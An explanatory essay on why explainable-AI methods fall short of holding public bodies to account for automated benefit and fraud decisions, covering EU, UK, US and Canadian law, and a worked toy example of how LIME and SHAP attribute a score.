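# The limits of explainable AI in holding public bodies to account for automated decisions

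## What an explanation of an automated decision is, and what public accountability requires

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of techniques for explaining why a computer model produced a particular output. Interest in it grew as public bodies began to use models to help decide who receives a benefit, which tax returns to inspect, who gets a visa and where to send police patrols. Many governments and regulators treat such explanations as a way to hold those bodies to account, and some laws call for them. Researchers in computer science, law and public administration disagree about how much the explanations can help.

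Suppose a benefits agency runs every claim through a model that estimates the risk of fraud. One claimant's file scores 0.87 out of 1, above the agency's threshold, and her payments stop. When she asks why, the agency sends her a bar chart of the factors that mattered most: three changes of address in twelve months, a recently opened bank account, and a gap in her earnings record. Real claimants have been given less explanation than this. *Risky business*, Stevens's article for the British charity Child Poverty Action Group, describes people whose benefits stopped for months after they were flagged as a high fraud risk. The MP Kate Osamor told Parliament that 29 constituents had contacted her about indefinite suspensions, and that she had heard few reasons beyond a suspicion of fraud.

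If the method behind the chart works well, the chart is evidence that these inputs raised the claimant's score. It doesn't show whether she really moved three times, whether frequent moves are a lawful reason to stop a payment, or whether anyone at the agency opened her file before stopping hers. An engineer who maintains the model could learn something from the chart, and so could the claimant if the agency has the wrong number of addresses for her. A judge deciding whether the agency acted lawfully would need almost all of the evidence from other sources.

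### Models, rules and explanations

Older government software applies rules that programmers have coded from the regulations, such as refusing an application if monthly income exceeds a limit. To build a machine-learned model, developers instead give a learning program many past cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, describes one benefit-fraud system as predicting future fraud from historical data without a human having explicitly programmed it. In such a system, no official decided how much a factor such as a change of address should count.

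In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, the public administration scholar Madalina Busuioc (2020) separates the reasons why the resulting calculation can be hard to follow. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, each layer combining the results of the one before. The prediction may depend on thousands of intermediate quantities and millions of weights. Training selects those quantities because they help prediction, and they need not match anything people have a word for. A model of this size is too large for a person to follow even when every weight is open to inspection. A supplier may also keep a model secret for commercial reasons, which prevents outsiders from examining even a simple one.

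One answer is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its full calculation. For example, a scorecard might give two points for a new bank account, three for an address that appears on another claim and one for a gap in earnings, and refer any claim with four points or more. A claimant with a new account and a shared address has five points, and she, her adviser or a judge can redo the sum. Such models can be as accurate as more complex ones. Busuioc cites work in which models with two or three inputs performed as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with 137 inputs that American courts use to predict reoffending.

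A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a complex model's output afterwards, leaving the model unchanged. It is a local explanation if it covers one decision rather than the model's behaviour as a whole. The claimant's chart is a type of local explanation called feature importance, which uses numbers to show how much each input contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for producing one. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, for example that the claimant's payments would have continued with one move instead of three. An attention map shows which parts of a text or image a neural network weighted most.

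The fidelity of each of these explanations is how closely it matches what the model computes. Some gap is hard to avoid, because the model's own variables would mean nothing to a reader and the separate method may have to use different ones. The scorecard has no such gap because its calculation is also its explanation.

### Systems that decide and systems that advise

Some systems issue decisions with no official involved. Others advise an official. Busuioc called these "mixed" and considered them the more common kind in the public sector. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published in December 2025, describes one. Universal Credit is a British social security benefit, and a new claimant can ask for an advance on the first payment. A machine learning model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. Requests with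 high scores go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the score or know that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against bias.

DWP says that no automated decision-making takes place. Yet the same record compares payment times with those for requests that are "approved automatically", so a person decides only the referred requests.

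An explanation of this model would account for a referral but not a refusal, because the employee never saw the score and based the refusal on what was in the file. Busuioc therefore wants any mixed system to be explained in terms of both how the model reached its output and what part that output played in the official's decision. In some systems, officials have less freedom than the word "advise" suggests. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, reports that council officers using risk scores for people who claimed housing and council tax benefits could sometimes raise a score but could not lower one that looked wrong.

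### Accountability as a relation

In everyday political talk, "accountable" means little more than responsible or well run. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor, who may be an official or a whole organisation, and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

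The actor informs the forum, the two debate, and then the forum judges. Punishment must be possible but does not have to occur. An ombudsman who cannot impose a penalty still counts as a forum, because a parliament can act on the ombudsman's findings. Publishing information does not by itself create accountability in this sense, because no particular forum has to examine it.

The claimant's agency answers to several forums at once. Bovens lists political forums (parliament, voters, the media), courts, administrative bodies such as auditors and ombudsmen, professional associations, and social groups such as charities. They apply different standards and may reach different verdicts on the same conduct. They also face what he calls the problem of many hands. A data team built the fraud model, a manager set the threshold, a minister approved the scheme and a caseworker processed the file, so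 it is hard to say who was responsible for stopping the payment. Courts often avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account.

Accountability has other definitions, and the choice between them matters for explainable AI. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares Bovens's definition with that of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, for whom accountability includes the right to punish an actor that fails to explain or justify its decisions. Lindberg treats punishing the actor for the decisions themselves as a separate right. An agency that gives a full account of itself has therefore done most of what Lindberg's definition requires, whereas Bovens's definition also requires the forum to judge the agency's conduct. Work on algorithms has mostly followed Bovens.

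Busuioc applies his stages to AI in government. Information is scarce because models are opaque, secret or both. Debate has to cover both the model's calculation and the value choices its designers made, such as which of two incompatible definitions of fairness it should satisfy. A forum cannot question those choices if nobody has disclosed them. Judgement and redress also suffer, since people who cannot tell what went wrong cannot easily get it put right. Busuioc advises preferring interpretable models wherever the stakes for individuals are high, and holds that officials must still give reasons whatever tools they buy.

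### Neighbouring terms

People often use the following words as if they were interchangeable. They describe different things, and an agency can provide one without the others.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the claimant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Information about the system is open to outsiders | The agency publishes a description of its fraud model |
| Explanation | An account of how an output came about | The chart shows that changes of address raised her score most |
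| Justification | A showing that the decision was right under the applicable rule, given the true facts | The agency cites the regulation that let it stop the payment and proves that her case falls under it |
| Contestability | The ability to challenge a past decision and have it reversed if wrong | She proves to a tribunal that two of the moves were clerical errors, and the agency pays her |
| Recourse | The ability to get a better decision in future by changing one's circumstances | She stays at one address for a year and her next claim succeeds |

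Recourse can conflict with contestability. Advising someone to stay at one address treats the earlier decision as settled, and doesn't help a person who never moved.

Transparency can also be partial. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP's published record withholds the answers in 17 fields, many of them about data, on the ground that disclosure could help fraudsters. In the same article, Caroline Selman of Public Law Project notes that a person can appeal against a refusal under freedom of information law, but not against a gap in one of these records.

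### Who reads an explanation, and why public bodies are different

A claimant wants to know whether to appeal, and on what grounds. A caseworker wants to know whether to trust a particular score. A court looks for the legal basis and evidence for the decision. Auditors and legislatures are less concerned with single cases. An auditor asks how often the system is wrong and for whom, and a legislature asks whether the scheme is fair and worth its cost.

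For a long time, explanations mainly served engineers. *Explainability won't save AI*, by Jessica Newman for Brookings, draws on a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explainable AI. Most used it internally, so that engineers could run sanity checks and find spurious correlations, and they struggled to provide explanations to the people who used their systems.

An auditor or a legislature can learn a lot about a model without any explanation of individual scores, as the DWP model illustrates. The department compares the model's referrals with a random sample and reports that the model is about three times better at identifying fraud risk. According to Trendall, the department's most senior official told a parliamentary committee that staff had refused around 7,000 requests over three years after the model referred them, which directly saved less than £5 million. DWP's own fairness assessment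 found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff then refused both groups at the same rate.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, accepted the department's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Referrals could still differ by nationality, because other inputs may vary with it. A list of the model's inputs would not have shown the difference in referrals. The department found it through an outcome audit, which checks a system by examining its decisions and error rates.

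Automated decisions by a public body must meet a higher standard than those by a private firm because the public body exercises legal power, and can cut off an income or refuse entry to a country. The people it deals with cannot go elsewhere, whereas a borrower can try another bank. It also needs a lawful ground for each decision. A benefits agency may not refuse an eligible person because she resembles past fraudsters, even though a lender may, within the limits of consumer and equality law, turn away an applicant because her data resemble those of people who defaulted.

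In CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, for example, everyone who qualifies is entitled to the benefit, and the county must send each applicant a notice with the legal basis for its decision (Sunny, 2025, *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*). That notice is often the only public record of how the county applied the rules, so any challenge begins with it.

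### The objections, and the case for explanations

The case against relying on explainable AI to hold public bodies to account has three parts.

1. A post-hoc explanation describes how a model produced its output. Whether a decision was right depends on the true facts and on the policy requirements, meaning the conditions that a statute, regulation or official policy sets for the decision or for how officials make it. An accurate description of the model is compatible with a breach of those requirements, so it does not show that the decision met them.
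2. An explanation has an effect only through a reader. Readers may follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or stop looking for such evidence (automation bias). They may follow it mainly when it fits their existing beliefs or stereotypes (selective adherence), or they may misread the explanation. An accurate explanation can therefore leave a wrong decision standing.
3. A forum has to examine conduct before it can judge it. Public systems handle cases in very large numbers (DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25), and nobody can check an explanation for every one. Most explanations will go unexamined.

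If these points hold, explanations alone cannot establish that a public body's automated decisions comply with the rules. The objection about rules applies most widely. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) states that such methods identify influential inputs but do not show whether the prediction respects any norm. Sunny extends the point to interpretable models, since a model that everyone can read may still apply a criterion with no basis in law. Busuioc's preferred remedy would therefore fix poor fidelity without answering this objection.

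Defenders of explanations can reply that engineers use them to find faults, and that a fault removed before launch never affects a claimant. Explanations also help people appeal. The woman with the bar chart knows which fact to check, and without it she might have sent the agency proof of her income when the problem was her address. Busuioc adds that such challenges work as fire alarms, alerting an agency to errors it would otherwise repeat. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) treats explanations as one part of a wider system of institutional accountability, alongside audits, documentation and ways to obtain redress.

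A more radical reply is to compare the model with the official it replaces. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) cites evidence from cognitive science that people often cannot accurately report what influenced their judgements. When an examiner denies a disability claim, nobody can verify that the written reasons reflect the thinking behind the denial. The law has long accepted this and required officials to document their reasons, which makes them answerable for what they say they did. On this view, it is unfair to reject an explanation of a model because it is approximate and produced after the event. A model even has an advantage over an official, because an investigator can rerun it with one input changed.

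The comparison is fair with respect to what causes a decision. But a court reviewing an official's written reasons needs them to state a rule and the facts that bring the case under it, so that it can check the rule against the statute and the facts against the evidence. The reasons can do this even if they are not a true record of her thoughts. A chart of influential factors does not give the court a rule to check, even if it accurately reflects the model.

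## What the law asks a public body to explain

The claimant with the bar chart could rely on two kinds of law. Statutes on data protection and AI, most of them recent, entitle people to information about automated decisions. Administrative law, which is much older, requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions whether or not a computer was involved. The European Union has the most detailed rules of the first kind, so we will assume that her agency is in a member state.

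### The GDPR and two credit-scoring cases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal information in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them. Public bodies usually need legal authorisation. The article itself guarantees human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the decision only in the contract and consent cases. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide "suitable measures" to protect the person, so people's safeguards depend partly on what their national parliament wrote.

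Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides courts but creates no rights. France and Hungary wrote an explicit right into national law before the question was settled (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025, *The explanation dialogues*).

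The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has since settled much of the argument in two cases about private credit scores. The first, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions. The German court hearing the case saw a gap in protection, because the lender took the decision but only the agency knew how the score was calculated. The CJEU closed the gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

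By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a benefits agency even if a caseworker signs each letter. If caseworkers nearly always follow the risk score, a court could treat the score as the decision. The ruling would be harder to apply to a system like DWP's, in which the employee never sees the score.

The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The assessment company told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor,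 and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

The CJEU held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. It said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This comes close to recommending a counterfactual explanation, though the court did not require one. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which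 then decides how much the person may see.

The word "actually" in the judgment means that the explanation must be true, but the short, readable account that the court prefers gives readers little to check it against. The expert's list would have given them more. A claimant who suspects that her bar chart is wrong will usually need a regulator or a judge to obtain the material behind it.

Public bodies can also fall outside these rules. Article 23 allows EU and national legislation to restrict the right of access for certain public purposes, including taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A separate directive covers police work.

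### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more of the mixed systems in which an official takes the final decision, because its right to an explanation does not depend on full automation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then require the deployer (the organisation using the system, here the agency) to give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

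Annex III of the Act lists most of the high-risk uses. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, points out that the list includes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance on behalf of public authorities. It also includes many uses in policing and migration. A model that selects tax returns for inspection will often fall outside the list, because the Act's preamble keeps the administrative work of tax authorities out of the law enforcement category.

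Two further articles concern how companies build high-risk systems. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes standard documents to accompany explanations as one way of meeting that requirement. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The article mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid but does not prescribe any.

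In July 2026 the EU postponed both articles. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not amend Article 86. That article has no special date, so it applies from 2 August 2026 under the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces.

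Read literally, the law therefore already gives people a right to an explanation. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is among those postponed. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, conclude that the right takes practical effect only from the later date. Until a court rules on this, an agency that receives a request today has an argument for refusing it.

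Systems already in use have even longer to comply. The Act will apply to a high-risk system introduced before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An agency that launched its fraud model this year and does not significantly change the design could therefore run it until then without meeting these duties.

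| Provision | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Explain a solely automated decision to the person on request | Applies |
| GDPR Article 22 | Make solely automated decisions only under an exception, with safeguards | Applies |
| AI Act Article 13 | Build high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
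| AI Act Article 14 | Build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act Article 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unamended and formally applicable, but practical effect disputed |

The GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, in the same package as the AI Act changes, and these were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

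### The older duty to give reasons

The EU treaties required EU institutions to give reasons for their acts long before these statutes. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. Both provisions bind EU institutions, and national administrative law commonly places a similar duty on national agencies. The person affected and the court both rely on these reasons in a legal challenge.

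In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the CJEU held that an institution must in principle give the person its reasons together with its decision, and that it cannot remedy their absence by supplying them once the case is in court.

American law has a stricter rule. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), federal courts have judged an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court restated the rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In September 2017 the department's acting head had ended DACA, a programme that shielded from deportation some people who had arrived in the United States as children. A district court found her reasons inadequate, and in June 2018 her successor issued a memorandum giving further reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider the new grounds. It said an agency in that position can either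 explain its original reasoning more fully or make a new decision on new grounds, following the procedure required for one. Because the successor had left the original decision in place, she could elaborate on its reasons but not add new ones.

The Court argued that the rule lets people respond to an agency's real grounds in time, and gives the public some confidence that those grounds weren't just adopted for convenience in litigation. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed about the rule's scope. He thought it barred only explanations invented by lawyers in court, and he considered a later memorandum from the head of the department to be the agency's own explanation.

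A post-hoc explanation of a model fits badly with this rule. Suppose the agency stopped the claimant's payments in March with a letter that mentioned only a suspicion of fraud. In September, facing a judicial challenge, it runs SHAP on her file for the first time and submits the resulting bar chart. Nobody at the agency had the chart in March, so nobody could have relied on it. If a caseworker made the decision, the court wants that caseworker's reasons, which may have nothing to do with the factors that affected the score.

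If the decision was fully automatic, the agency can reasonably argue that the model made its calculation in March and the chart only describes that calculation more fully, which *Regents* allows. This argument works only if the agency kept the same version of the model and the same inputs, and the chart matches what the model computed. But in September, when the agency chose the method, the comparison data and the number of factors to display, it already knew what it needed to defend. This resembles picking convenient reasons after the fact, which the rule exists to prevent.

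Generating the chart in March and enclosing it with the letter would remove the objection about timing, but the chart would still not give a legal ground for the decision. The timing rule matters less where a tribunal rehears the whole case and makes its own decision, as British social security tribunals do.

### Rules for government AI in the United States, Britain and Canada

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to send a brief statement of the grounds when they deny a written application. Rules specific to AI add little to this. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" federal systems. Agencies must test such a system, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight, and offer a route to human review or appeal. These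 practices don't include explaining an individual output.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make most kinds of significant decision without meaningful human involvement, with tighter limits for sensitive data. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Central government departments must also publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. DWP's record for its advances model describes the system but not any individual claimant's case.

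Canada is more specific about what an explanation must contain. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, and the duties it imposes increase with a system's likely impact. When a department uses such a system in refusing someone a benefit, the explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, and its output. It must also justify the decision, including the main factors behind it, and tell the person how to challenge it. The directive lists the output and the justification as separate items, so a department that sent only the claimant's bar chart would not comply.

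### Whether explanation tools meet such duties

State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge common explanation methods against the GDPR. They presented several types of explanation for a constructed case in which a bank's automated system decides on a credit application. Some explanations gave feature importance, calculated with SHAP, while others were contrastive, comparing the applicant with similar people who received the opposite result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

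The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not conclude that any method complied. The experts' judgments of lawfulness depended closely on whether an explanation would help the applicant exercise her rights, above all the right to contest the decision. With so few participants, the study can identify problems but not measure how widely lawyers perceive them. The researchers also designed it while the AI Act was still a draft, before the CJEU had ruled on what a meaningful explanation requires. The experts' emphasis on contesting a decision nevertheless agrees with the court's later reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

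Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether better instructions produce better explanations. Their participants were 194 students in an American graduate course on software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had worked or interned in the field. Each student received a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the eye, and spent about eight hours writing explanations of it. Some explanations covered the whole system, as in a handbook for nurses, and others covered a single result, as in a handout for a patient.

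In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six policy texts at random. Half of the texts were a single sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for clear, timely and accessible explanations. The other half added a detailed list of requirements. Each text gave its purpose as human dignity or effective collaboration between people and AI, or gave none. The students assessed their own compliance, and their grades did not depend on it.

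The wording made little difference. Nearly all the individual explanations (98%) highlighted parts of the eye image. Students usually produced the highlighting with a ready-made tool and often didn't say what it meant. One student printed the numerical SHAP values for the top row of pixels. Students often claimed to have met requirements they had plainly missed.

In the second experiment, another 70 students all received the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. Compliance rose for almost every requirement but stayed low for some. Only 20% said which personal data the system had used, and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm. The policy required text at an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old. Across both experiments, only four individual explanations met this standard, no student met it for both parts of the task, and no submission complied with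 the whole policy.

Enforcement improved the quality of the explanations even less. The researchers judged that 87.7% of the individual explanations in the first experiment, and 85.7% in the second, required expertise in machine learning to understand. The one significant improvement was that more explanations, especially the general ones, took account of how people would use the device. A few students did write suitable explanations, such as a handout telling the patient in plain words that the scan showed a serious condition, what it could do to her sight, and that she should see a specialist urgently.

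*The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025) reports very similar results from 124 participants. It almost certainly analyses the same students as the larger paper, so the two should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Tjaden co-wrote the larger paper, both papers use the same device and six policy conditions, and the six groups in the larger paper's first experiment add up to exactly 124.

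Among students given the short policy, 58% claimed that their explanation served the policy's purpose, compared with 28% of those given the long one, although only the long policy asked for evidence of this. An agency's own claim that its explanations are adequate may be similarly unreliable.

These experiments are limited evidence about government. The students worked alone on a medical device, without access to patients or nurses, whereas an agency can employ lawyers and designers and test its letters on claimants. The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker than the one among the six policy texts, because the second group took the course in a different semester and was told who its readers were. Even so, the policy's wording closely resembles that of the statutes, and people with technical training did not know how to turn it into something a patient could use.

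### What the texts leave undefined

Most of the legal standards rely on general adjectives. The GDPR requires "meaningful" information, Article 86 of the AI Act requires "clear and meaningful" explanations, and Article 13 of the same Act requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent". *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) compared official strategies, reports, laws and standards from the EU, the United States and Britain with the research on explanations. It found that the documents often used coarse notions of what an explanation is, and that there was no consensus on what makes one valid. This gives the organisation supplying the explanation wide discretion, which it can use to appear accountable with little effort. The survey predates the final AI Act and the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, but neither defines what makes an explanation valid.

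One argument for leaving the standard open is that a fixed format would suit some readers badly. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) calls the usual explanation methods inadequate for credit scoring and argues for reading "explanation" broadly. An open standard lets a court adopt that reading and ask for the grounds of a decision as well as how the model works.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) contrasts Article 86 with the more exact Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which applies when an online platform removes a user's post or restricts an account. The platform must state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under that ground, and how to seek redress. Article 86 gives no such list for a person whose benefits stop, although national administrative law may provide one.

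Even a list of what an explanation must contain would not settle how accurate it has to be. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", but neither its judgments nor any of the statutes and directives described here sets a minimum level of fidelity or a way to measure it. If SHAP ranked the claimant's changes of address first and LIME ranked her new bank account first, a court could not determine from these texts which chart the agency should have sent her.

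## How feature importance, counterfactuals and attention maps are produced, and what each one states

SHAP and LIME measure different things, so they can rank the same inputs differently even when both run correctly. Counterfactuals, attention maps and the other common methods measure still other things. The easiest way to see what each result means is to apply all the methods to a model small enough to calculate by hand.

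Suppose an agency pays food assistance to one-person households. Under its rule, an applicant is ineligible only if her monthly income exceeds $2,082. The agency screens applications with a model that adds up three numbers:

score = 0.2 + 0.4 (if the applicant has made two or more earlier claims) + 0.2 (if she has lived at her address for under a year)

The system denies any application that scores above 0.5. Income is an input to the model but does not affect the score. Half of all applicants have two or more earlier claims, and half have been at their address for under a year. The two conditions are independent of each other and of income, so the applicants fall into four groups of equal size, and the average score across all applicants is 0.5.

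| Earlier claims | Time at address | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Under a year | 0.8 | Denied |
| Two or more | A year or more | 0.6 | Denied |
| Fewer than two | Under a year | 0.4 | Paid |
| Fewer than two | A year or more | 0.2 | Paid |

Applicant A has an income of $1,900 a month and applicant B has an income of $2,300. Both have made several earlier claims and moved recently, so both score 0.8 and are denied.

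### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any model without looking inside it. A complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME looks for a simple formula that imitates the model there. For A's file it works like this:

1. List the items to explain, here her earlier claims, her short stay and her income.
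2. Make many copies of the file, replacing a random selection of the items in each, and run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original file and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Pick a limited number of items and fit a linear formula to the weighted scores.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the sum of the squared gaps between g and the real model f over the copies, weighted by π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

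LIME reports 0.4 for A's earlier claims, 0.2 for her short stay at the address and 0 for her income, because these are the amounts by which the score falls whenever a copy removes or changes that item. LIME reports the same values for B. The weights make no difference here because the model is a linear formula in these items.

The range and weighting of LIME's altered copies affect its result when the input is a number rather than a yes-or-no condition. Suppose A moved in four months ago, and the agency runs LIME on the number of months at the address instead of on whether it is under a year. If the copies range from two to six months, all are under a year, so the score stays the same and LIME gives the address a weight of zero. If the copies are spread evenly from zero to 24 months and weighted equally, the best-fitting straight line falls by 0.0125 per month. Neither result shows that the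 model's score changes only once, at twelve months.

A linear weight indicates roughly how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, but that sensitivity may differ for a larger change. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) describe this as a problem of curvature. They also describe a problem of dependence between inputs, using the example of someone who would accept that a small creature is a spider only if it has both eight legs and no wings. Separate weights for legs and wings cannot express that belief.

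The agency must also decide which output to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues allow either a probability or a yes-or-no result. If the agency runs LIME on A's denial instead of her score, claims get a weight of 1 and the address gets 0, because time at the address never changes a decision in this model. Whether her move "mattered" therefore depends on whether she meant its effect on the score or on the denial. The random copies also make the results vary, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines as one reason to doubt a LIME result.

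Even a rough local formula can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. Using LIME, they found that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

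In A's case the LIME output supports this statement:

> A linear formula was fitted to the model's scores for altered copies of this file, with more weight on the copies most like it. The best fit adds 0.4 for two or more earlier claims, 0.2 for less than a year at the address, and nothing for income.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players and the score is the payoff. For each set of inputs S, let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in S have A's values and the others vary as they do in a reference population. With all applicants as the reference population:

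- v(nothing known) = 0.5
- v(claims) = 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7
- v(address) = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6
- v(claims and address) = 0.8

Adding income to any of these sets leaves the value unchanged.

Now imagine opening A's file one item at a time. If her claims come first, the expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and her address then takes it to 0.8. If her address comes first, the score goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.8. Claims add 0.2 and the address adds 0.1 in either order. In most models the order does matter, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The general formula for input i, with n inputs in total, is

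φᵢ = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. For claims, with n = 3, it gives

⅓(0.7 − 0.5) + ⅙(0.8 − 0.6) + ⅙(0.7 − 0.5) + ⅓(0.8 − 0.6) = 0.2

The same calculation gives 0.1 for the address and 0 for income. Adding all three values to the average gives the score: 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8. B has the same values as A because the formula doesn't use the only input on which they differ.

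LIME gives earlier claims a score of 0.4 and SHAP gives them 0.2. Both scores are right because the methods make different comparisons. LIME compares having two or more earlier claims with having fewer, while SHAP compares A with the whole population, half of whom also have two or more.

People sometimes prefer SHAP because Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that divide a score into a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions add up to the model's output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes in a way that leaves its effect the same or larger. But the theorem applies only after someone has defined v, which requires deciding what counts as an "absent" input. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed that researchers have defined this in several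 ways with very different results, and concluded that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice.

The reference population, or baseline, is the easiest of these choices to see. The table below recalculates A's values for four reference groups.

| Reference group | Average score | Claims | Address | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Everyone the agency paid | 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0 |
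| Applicants who only just qualified (score 0.4) | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone the agency denied | 0.7 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.8. When A is compared with other denied applicants, her earlier claims disappear from the chart because those applicants all have earlier claims too. Her address is then the only factor shown, although it could not have changed the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, built a similar toy case with two population groups. For the same model and the same person, switching the reference data from one group to the whole dataset moved almost all of the credit from one input to the other.

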